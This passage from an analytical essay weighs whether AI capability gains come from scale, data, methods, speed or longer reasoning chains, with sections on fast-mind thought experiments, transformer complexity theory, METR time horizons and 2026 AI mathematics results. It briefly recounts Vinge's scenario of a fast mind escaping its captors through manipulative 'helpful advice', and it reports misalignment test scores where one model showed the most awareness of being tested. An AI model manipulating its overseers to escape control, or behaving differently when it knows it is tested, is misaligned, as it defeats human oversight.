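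Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, split algorithmic progress differently, into better data and better recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, then trained small models on combinations of these, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under a doubling of efficiency each year.

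The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, and the sum of their effects explained 88% of the variance in the scores. But these models used ten million times less compute than the 10²⁶ in McCandlish's statement. Patel and Han expect careful filtering of data to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think their test undervalues the recipes. Much of the work on network design went into preventing breakdowns that occur only in large training runs, such as numbers inside the network growing out of control or the chips running out of memory.

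The history of scaling includes the development of methods that made it possible. Anthropic describes ordinary progress as a cycle in which researchers scale something up, find out what breaks, fix it and try again. A graph of ability against compute makes the gains from those fixes look like gains from scale.

### Whether methods only draw out what scale put there

In reply to Kaplan's matched pairs, people who credit scale with nearly everything argue that a model that has learned to predict trillions of words has already picked up how mathematicians argue and how programmers find bugs. On this view, post-training teaches the model to use this knowledge reliably, and o3 could do more than GPT-4o because OpenAI had learned to get more out of much the same base. Pachocki called this "harnessing". According to Faisal, Kaplan himself treats loss as a rough guide to the least a model can do,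 not the most, which is at least compatible with this view.

The reply is plausible, and some older evidence fits it. In the 2022 results, fine-tuning on instructions helped only a large model, which would fit if the small ones had no ability to draw out, although another team later got it to work in a smaller one. But the reply can't be refuted as it stands, because whatever ability a model has after post-training, someone can say that it was there all along. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, so "there" has to mean something stricter, such as that the model can produce the answer in a feasible number of attempts. Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond that is a separate question, which depends on what repeated sampling from the base model can produce.

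A grid like Patel and Han's would test the role of scale more directly. A developer would take base models of several sizes, post-train one copy of each with an older method and another with a newer one, and allow every model the same amount of thinking when it answers. Suppose the old method brings a small base to 110 index points and a large one to 130. If the new method brings them to 112 and 150, it needs a strong base to work well, and scale accounts for much of what it achieves. If it brings them to 125 and 145, it adds 15 points at either size, and the idea that it merely brings out abilities scale had already produced looks much weaker.

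Ivanov assumes the second outcome, since his equation adds the effect of time to the effect of loss. His code is public, so anyone could add a term for the product of time and loss to test whether newer methods help strong base models more. With 19 models, the estimate would probably be too imprecise to settle much.

Anthropic has most of what a better test needs. Four of its models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, went into post-training as one batch, on successively larger and stronger base models. Kaplan published their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, which fell from 3.19 for Haiku to 2.67 for Fable (lower is better). He calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable scored highest on awareness of being tested. For ability, 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI only for the top two models, with 0.243 and 177.4 for Opus and 0.237 and 179.4 for Fable. The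 two-point difference in AECI is small and comes from a single batch. The same figures for Haiku and Sonnet would show what a stronger base adds when post-training stays about the same. Running the previous year's post-training on the same four bases would then show what the newer post-training adds to each.

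## The argument that a faster mind could do new things

Researchers can compare a small model with a large one, but nobody has run the same human-level mind at two very different speeds. The case that speed alone would bring new abilities therefore rests on arguments and thought experiments. Much of the discussion goes back to three writers.

### Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argues, the prisoner could work out "helpful advice" that incidentally led to an escape. Five years of planning would take less than three minutes of the captors' time. The prisoner's only advantage over them is having far more time to think between their moves.

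Vinge calls such a mind weakly superhuman. He says a strongly superhuman one would need more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind", though he admits it is hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence. He separates two kinds of runaway progress. In a speed explosion, machines as intelligent as humans design computer chips and double their own speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the total never exceeds four years. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent successor.

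Machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse, but Chalmers points out that the two kinds of gain work well together. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, ten generations produce a machine about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent in just under four years. Without the gains in speed, the same ten generations would take 20 years. The added speed makes later generations arrive sooner but doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits would stop the series at some point.

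Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a third form besides the fast mind and the smarter one, a collective superintelligence made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present mind or organisation. Bostrom argues that any of the three could in time develop the technology to build the other two, which he calls their "indirect reach". This only weakly supports the idea that speed brings new abilities, because Bostrom thinks present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that people can eventually build any one of the three.

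A mind's "direct reach", meaning what it can do without first building a better mind, depends more on its form. Bostrom expects speed to help most with tasks that take many sequential steps, and numbers to help most with work that people can divide. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thinks quality would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other two, for practical purposes, could not.

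### A thousand years before dinner

At a million times human speed, an eight-hour day contains eight million hours of thought, or about 900 years.

| Speed-up | Thinking time in an eight-hour day | Calendar time for 1,000 years of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 9 years | 5 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 913 years | 9 hours |

Bostrom rounds the last row up to a millennium. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* also quotes him as saying that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That seems about right, since four hours would give it four and a half years of thinking time. He also imagines it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a fall from table height takes 0.4 seconds, which would seem to it like just over an hour.

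The argument from these figures to new abilities can be set out in steps:

1. Some problems would take a capable human mind about a thousand years of thought.
2. No person has a thousand years to think.
3. A copy of that mind running a million times faster would have them in under nine hours.
4. The copy would keep making progress for all that time.
5. If a mind can never have the time that a problem requires, the problem is out of its reach.
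6. The faster copy could therefore solve problems that are out of the person's reach.

No single step of the copy's thinking is new. Premise 5 takes the argument from "sooner" to "new" by treating a shortage of time as a lack of ability. As with the fast scientist, the conclusion fails if "out-of-reach ability" is meant in the strict sense, because a person who lived for a thousand years would solve the problem too.

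The conclusion is stronger when the deadline is part of the task. Someone with pencil and paper could calculate how to fire the engines of a falling rocket, but it would crash before they finished, and so would the next one. Vinge's prisoner likewise needs a plan before the captors react. In such cases a faster mind can do something that a slower one of the same kind never could, although this depends on the task's deadline as much as on the mind's speed.

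Premise 2 also does not account for people handing on unfinished work. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. When work on a problem can be handed on, a fast mind reaches a result that humanity might have reached anyway. Handing on fails only if each newcomer needs more than a lifetime to catch up. Suppose a problem requires 80 years of study before anyone can take a useful first step, and people cannot divide the study among themselves. No succession of people would ever take that step, but a mind with 900 years would have 820 left to work on the problem. Bostrom thinks some problems have too many interdependent parts for people to solve piecemeal, but he can describe them only in general terms.

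There is almost no evidence for premise 4. Bostrom worries that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut after so long alone, and that a brain with a fixed number of neurons must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns. Vinge guesses that a mind sped up a millionfold would burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks would be 57,000 years for the mind). Elsewhere in the essay he suggests a shorter limit, writing that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop". At that speed, three thousand years pass in 26 hours. The thousand years in premise 1 are within both of these guessed limits.

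### A dog's mind at high speed

The best-known objection to the idea that speed alone produces new abilities comes from Vinge himself, who imagines running a dog's mind at high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He expects not, and concludes that speed only multiplies the abilities a mind already has. He adds that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first, but then much of the difference would be due to the rewiring.

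Whether a human mind would do better depends on how well it builds on its own earlier thinking. To adapt the earlier formula for a group's stock of techniques to a single mind, suppose the mind has one good idea a year and keeps a fixed share of its stock of ideas from each year to the next.

| Share kept each year | Ideas after 50 years | Ideas after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
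| 99% | 39 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 49 | 632 |
| 100% | 50 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the mind reaches its limit within 50 years and gains nothing from the other 950. A dog is presumably in this position or a worse one. People who keep notes are nearer the bottom of the table, as long as they can find and still understand them. A small difference in retention therefore determines whether a huge gain in speed helps at all. The dog objection refutes the claim that speed would improve every mind, but it is much weaker against a mind that can write.

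Tool-assisted speedruns of video games provide a rough test with human players. The player advances the game one frame at a time, takes as long as needed to choose each button press, and then plays the recording back at normal speed. At 60 frames a second, ten seconds of thought per frame makes the player 600 times as fast relative to the game. These runs use routes and glitches that nobody could manage live, so extra thinking time does make new kinds of play possible, mostly by removing the deadline on each press. But the players can also go back and try again after a mistake, which speed alone would not allow. Slow play also may not be what revealed the glitches, since people can find them by accident in ordinary games.

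### Whether quality is only speed and memory

An opposite argument also challenges the distinction between speed and quality. It holds that no mind could be better than a human one in kind, because people can already compute anything, given time. It starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. As far as anyone knows, a Turing machine can compute whatever any computer can, and a person with enough paper can follow the same rules by hand. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant infers that a quality superintelligence would seem to be just a radically faster human.

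The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about explanation. He regards people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could understand. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he expects AI to arrive in "a jump to universality" from something much less powerful. On this view, one great difference in kind separates the dog from people, and a mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory. That would explain why extra speed is useful to a person but not to the dog.

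On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host objected that some people seem unable to do certain tasks, such as explaining quantum computing. Deutsch replied that if a failure affects 24% of the population, its cause must be in their software (roughly, the ideas in their minds) rather than the hardware of their brains. This is a poor inference, because a common failing can have a physical cause. Short-sightedness, for example, affects more than 24% of people in many countries, and it comes from the shape of the eye.

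A better case for universality comes from one of Bostrom's own examples of missing faculties. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes, but someone with the condition could measure the pitch of each note with a device and look up the sequence in a book of melodies. This would be slow for a human but almost instant for a mind a million times faster, so a fast enough mind could replace at least some missing faculties with a procedure.

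However, someone has to supply the procedure. Bostrom accepts that most people could learn to carry out the rules of a Turing machine, but not that this would enable them to come up with general relativity. A person could follow instructions that lead to a theory without understanding the theory or knowing which instructions to follow. Another participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* remarks that a monkey with an extremely fast computer would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the computer to get them.

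A believer in universality could answer that finding a procedure is itself a computation, because a person could try every possible program in turn. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try, so a millionfold increase in speed would let the search cover programs only 20 bits longer, less than three characters of text.

Even with the right procedure, a person would soon need an absurd amount of time to carry it out. A large language model of about 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² arithmetic operations to produce one token, according to the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Someone who did one operation a second without sleeping would need between 3,000 and 32,000 years per token. At the higher figure, producing half a million tokens, the length of a few novels, would take longer than the universe has existed. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take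 more than 200 million times the age of the universe. A person sped up a millionfold would still need more than 200 times that age, and would have to leave no mistake uncorrected.

Universality is therefore compatible with a gap in ability that no realistic speed-up could close. According to one reply in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, "quantitative limitations amount to qualitative limitations in this case," and a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which people don't have.

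Smaller gaps in quality may be gaps in speed and memory. People can hold four or five items in working memory, and Bostrom suggests that a mind that could hold more might see at once what people have to work out laboriously. If thinking about a set of items means trying them in every order, nine items take about 3,000 times as many trials as five. A mind that held five items but ran 3,000 times faster, and kept notes, might handle nine items in the time an ordinary mind takes to handle five. This would fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that much of the difference between apes and people is in capacity.

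### Faster minds and better methods

Another commenter on *Superintelligence 5* proposes a practical test for distinguishing speed from quality. Making a system steadily faster shortens every task in proportion, while steadily improving its quality can leave the time for a task unchanged for a while and then cut it abruptly.

The contributor's example, from computer science, is the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the number of links between the groups is at least 85% of the maximum possible. Suppose that a quick method guarantees 84% and that the only alternative is to check every division. For 100 points, a computer that checks a billion divisions a second would take about 20 trillion years. A computer a million times faster would still take 20 million years. But if someone improved the quick method's guarantee to 86%, the slower computer could do the task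 in seconds.

A better method's advantage also grows with the size of the problem, while a faster processor gives the same advantage at every size. A search that needs n² steps takes a million steps for 1,000 items, while one that needs n log n takes about 10,000. The second method is therefore 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. Another participant doubts that the distinction is so clear, since a designer who can search possible designs much faster may look cleverer. Someone who can run more trials also makes fewer errors, which usually counts as quality.

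The abruptness also depends on how people define the task. If the task has a fixed deadline, a steady increase in speed can produce a sudden change in results, as steady improvement does with exact-match scores. A mind that needs ten hours for a problem due in nine fails completely, but it succeeds if it becomes just over 11% faster. The proposed test works for tasks that may be finished late, and the case that speed alone brings new abilities is weakest for those tasks.

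### How fast present models think

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times. Bostrom uses this ten-millionfold gap to show how much faster machines could be, and some people assume AI already thinks that much faster than humans. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates the delays in Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that was one generation old when the post appeared. A language model mostly does matrix multiplications, which combine a list of numbers with a table of parameters.

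| Event on the A100 | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reading from the nearest memory | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Any matrix multiplication at all | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently | 100 microseconds | 141,000 |
| One token (200 efficient multiplications in a row) | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

The model writes one token every 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second. Each token depends on the ones before it, so handling many requests at once raises the total output without speeding up any single answer.

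At 50 tokens a second, the model was writing between five and ten times as fast as people read, and at least 20 times as fast as they type. Most adults read about four words a second, and 50 tokens make between 20 and 40 words. The post therefore overstates how fast people read when it describes the model's speed as not far from human reading speed.

The figure of 50 also reflects a choice to use the hardware efficiently. If every multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same calculation would give about 1,100 tokens a second, but most of the chip's capacity would be idle. By 2025 the chip company Cerebras was running models with hundreds of billions of parameters at more than 1,000 tokens a second, using hardware built for short delays that keeps a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. That is nearly 200 times human reading speed and roughly 750 times typing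 speed. In eight hours, a model running at that speed could produce as much text as a person typing nonstop for about eight months. Bostrom's millionfold mind would be more than a thousand times faster still.

Words are an imperfect measure of thought, because a person can grasp at a glance what a reasoning model takes thousands of tokens to work out. Another way to compare the two is to count the steps each performs in sequence. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does within a second takes little more than a hundred such steps. At 50 tokens a second, the model in the table performs 10,000 sequential multiplications in that time, about a hundred times as many. But the steps are not equivalent, and nobody knows how many of the model's steps equal one of the brain's.

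*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* nevertheless concludes that machine learning models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By one estimate, a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this compares total work and ignores how long an answer takes. A thousand accountants can do more arithmetic than one, but they won't finish a single long calculation any sooner. The argument about speed depends on the time taken to reach an answer, and by that measure the models were already faster than people.

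Higher clock speeds are unlikely to close the remaining gap. In Edge's *Communal Intelligence*, the physicist Seth Lloyd notes that processor speed stopped doubling long ago, although chips kept improving in other ways. In 2002, Intel sold a processor that ran at 3 billion ticks a second. Doubling every two years would have raised that to 96 billion by 2012, but IBM's fastest processor that year ran at 5.5 billion.

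The other way to reduce delay is to give each parameter its own circuit, so that all of a layer's multiplications happen at once. A commenter on the post about clock speeds estimates that such a machine could run a million times as fast as a brain. By the same commenter's estimate, a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, the A100's successor. Another replies that with 10¹⁵ circuits the chip would cover about two square kilometres. Because light takes time to cross a chip that large, a clock shared by the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second. Engineers could use many small chips with separate clocks, but each layer would still have to wait for signals from the layer before.

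The speed of light also creates a trade-off between a mind's speed and its size. Bostrom calculates how large a mind can be if a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. Nerve signals limit a brain to about 60 centimetres across, while electronic signals would allow a machine about 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. But for the machine to think a million times faster, the round trip must take a millionth of the time, which reduces the limit to about one metre.

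## What longer chains of computation allow

A mind can also take more steps without running faster. Developers can let a trained language model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, at the same speed and with the same parameters. If it then solves problems it could not solve before, the improvement can't be due to its size.

### The limits of answering at once

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, around a hundred in a large model. Each layer processes all the tokens of a question in parallel, but only after the previous layer has finished. A model that answers immediately therefore takes the same number of serial steps for a question of ten words as for one of ten thousand.

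TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their components can take majority votes and the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that transformers that answer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, as long as the precision of their internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ includes many problems, such as sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers, but it probably doesn't include tracking where objects end up after a long series of swaps.

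Imagine five cups in a row and someone who keeps swapping two of them:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |

Cup A ends up last. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up second, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. Writing down the row after every swap makes the task easy, because each new row depends only on the previous row and the next swap.

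The task is much harder without the written rows. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that computing the combined effect of many rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. Researchers generally assume that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, every transformer that answers at once must fail on some sequences of swaps once they are long enough. Asking it again does not help, because a guess about cup A is right one time in five and there is no way to tell which guess is right.

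"Long enough" may be very long, though. A network could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million, which might well fit in a hundred layers. Other problems have no known shortcut. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by N, and repeating. With N = 77 and a start of 3, the sequence runs 3, 9, 4, 16, 25. When N is huge and nobody knows its factors, the only known way to get the millionth number is to compute all the ones before it. Cryptographers have used this to build puzzles that take a set time to solve, however many computers work on them.

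### What written steps add

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on its own intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve |
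|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, at most |
| About n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the input once |
| Some power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of n |

The cups belong in the third row, because five cups have only 120 possible arrangements and a machine with 120 states can keep track of them. The proof for that row uses a slightly modified transformer. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes out T steps can carry out any circuit of T components, provided its internal lists of numbers get slightly longer as the input does. They also trained small transformers on rearrangements, repeated squaring and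 circuits. Writing out the steps greatly raised accuracy, most of all in networks with few layers.

Given the standard assumption, this is the clearest case in the dispute of an unchanged network gaining an ability that was out of its reach. The number of steps makes the difference. A slow computer will find cup A if it writes out every row, but even a very fast one will not if it has to answer in a single pass.

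*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends the argument from puzzles to practical work. It proposes that much of mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning is serial in the same way, so wider networks and more parallel hardware will not be enough for it. Repeating a computation helps only if later steps can build on earlier results. The paper proves, for example, that if the network inside a diffusion model is limited to TC⁰, so is the whole model, however many rounds of refinement it runs.

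None of these theorems shows that training will find the procedures. The proofs construct suitable parameters by hand, and Li and colleagues supplied the intermediate steps when they trained their networks. Models can also fail for reasons other than limited depth. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models for being unable to multiply numbers consistently. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a transformer of fixed depth could in principle do it without writing out intermediate steps, but the models of the time had not learned how.

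### Where the returns flatten

OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, o1's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation it used to answer. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes several times as much computation as the one before.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made one model reason for longer by removing its stop signal and adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30, and levelled off after about six extensions. Extending the reasoning too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The method was crude, and the model had little training in using longer reasoning.

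Long chains of computation can replace insight, up to a point. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes a problem about the parabola y = x² − 4 and a copy of it rotated by 60°. Language models worked through the algebra and solved a fourth-degree equation. A person can notice that the rotation has the same effect here as a reflection, which reduces the problem to finding where a line crosses the original parabola. Epoch AI found that Grok 4, a model from 2025, had improved mainly at grinding through more problems, more reliably. On harder problems, the difference in steps between the two approaches can be much larger, and a model that only grinds would run out of steps.

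A better model can need less thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) found that in Hex, a two-player board game, ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. At that rate, a player would need to search about 3,400 times as much to make up for a thousandfold difference in training. Within that range, more search can substitute for more training, which suggests a difference of degree rather than kind. But Hex programs look ahead by comparing many possible moves, so the figure combines the effects of longer chains and wider ones. Hex also has simple rules that provide a dependable check on every line of play.

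### Errors that accumulate

A long chain also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and no mistake gets repaired, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

sⁿ

| Steps in the task | s = 99% | s = 99.9% | s = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

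If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, the longest task it can complete at least half the time has about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the limit is about 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would be easy to overlook on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long. The same formula applies to exact-match scoring, but here the failures are real and not the result of a marking rule.

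In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as words came up. The prompt contained the whole plan and all the knowledge needed. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Scale therefore still improved performance where an ordinary benchmark would have shown no room for improvement.

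The independence assumption did not hold. Reliability fell as the task went on, only partly because the text grew longer. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more new ones. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before each answer largely avoided this problem, and they could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

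The formula also stops applying once something catches mistakes. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, s is 99%, and a checker rejects every wrong step so that the model can redo it. The model then finishes after an average of 1,010 attempted steps. Without the checker, about one run in 23,000 would succeed. A program that checks every line of a proof, or a set of tests for a piece of software, can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the model.

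### Time horizons

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR measured a model's time horizon. METR ran the model about eight times on each task and fitted an S-shaped curve to its chance of success against the logarithm of the time that human experts need. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A 40-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take human experts 40 hours, and the model may finish them in far less time.

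According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR updated the measure in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), crediting The Information for the update's main figures, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

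At that rate, the length of the tasks models can complete grows tenfold in a year. If the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a person takes to do it, and nothing else changes, the error rate per step has to fall to a tenth of its starting value over the same year. Such a fast decline could still happen smoothly, without models suddenly acquiring a special ability to do long tasks.

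However, a fixed reliability per step doesn't fully explain why models fail more often on longer tasks. If it did, a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. In 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so its 80% horizon should have been about an hour and a half, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. Tasks of equal length evidently differ a lot in difficulty, and some probably contain a step the model can't do at all.

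The horizons are also rough measurements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite METR was using by then had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, because only about 230 tasks covered the range from one second to more than 20 hours.

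The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers got the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

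Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise in Claude's horizon from about four minutes to an hour and a half in one year somewhat less impressive, since most of that rise, on a logarithmic scale, was in the easier range below 30 minutes.

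Progress has been slower where answers are hard to check. The 2026 update included open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Accumulating errors would explain some of this, because in such tasks the model gets no signal that it made a mistake an hour earlier. Training would also explain some of it, since reinforcement learning needs results that a program can score. More steps alone would help little with either problem.

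### Mathematics in 2026

Long chains of computation ought to help most in mathematics, because each step of a proof builds on earlier ones and a computer can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share solved in full at 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most were general proofs, and 42% came with a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

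Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues translate this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. An earlier set of ten problems cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, according to an OpenAI figure quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per problem, near the bottom of the range.

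A result that took three hours to compute may not have come from a single three-hour chain. At the 50 tokens a second calculated earlier for an A100 chip, one chain would produce 540,000 tokens in that time, about half of the lowest estimate. The model must have generated tokens faster than that or run several chains in parallel. The published totals are consistent with either, so they set only an upper limit on how many serial steps a result took.

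Still, the amounts of reasoning are small enough to suggest that length was not the main cause. Mathematicians had every reason to try the same thing with earlier models, and a few hundred dollars would already have bought them millions of tokens of reasoning, but they did not have OpenAI's new model. If the earlier models had only needed three hours to think, solutions to hundreds of open problems should have appeared sooner.

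OpenAI's record on First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose human solutions were unpublished when the challenge began, offers similar evidence. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI's early attempts were a "chaotic sprint" with people prompting the model by hand, but OpenAI considered a simple prompting strategy enough for a later model. The later model seems to have taken over some of the steering that people did before.

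The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros of the zeta function within a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean the model used far more than three hours of computation. If they are right, the model achieved with more computation what it had not achieved within the standard allowance, though the procedure may have differed in other ways too.

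The two explanations also depend on each other. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot check its work gains almost nothing from being allowed more than a few hundred steps. At 99.99%, it can use several thousand. A better model can therefore benefit from longer thought, and a test that gave old and new models the same short limit would miss much of the improvement. An informative experiment would run both on the same problems with several different limits. OpenAI's average for its successful results cannot replace that experiment, because it does not show how many problems the model would have solved in one hour or in thirty hours.

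### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks after OpenAI's release, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The first version filled more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. At one uncorrected error per 10,000 pages, a proof that long would contain about 25 errors on average, and the chance of it having none would be around one in 70 billion. The Lean version removed that problem, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

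The proof's length is a poor guide to how much thought the result required. Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof massively. The original Lean version had 17 million lines, and by 25 November another version had only 76,000, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). More than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary, though someone may have needed the long version to find the short one.

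In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and chose the real setting that matched it. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested, among other things, how long to make a chain of a certain construction, which stood in for a tool that is hard to find among the whole numbers. So a person largely chose the direction, and Claude did a growing share of the work that followed.

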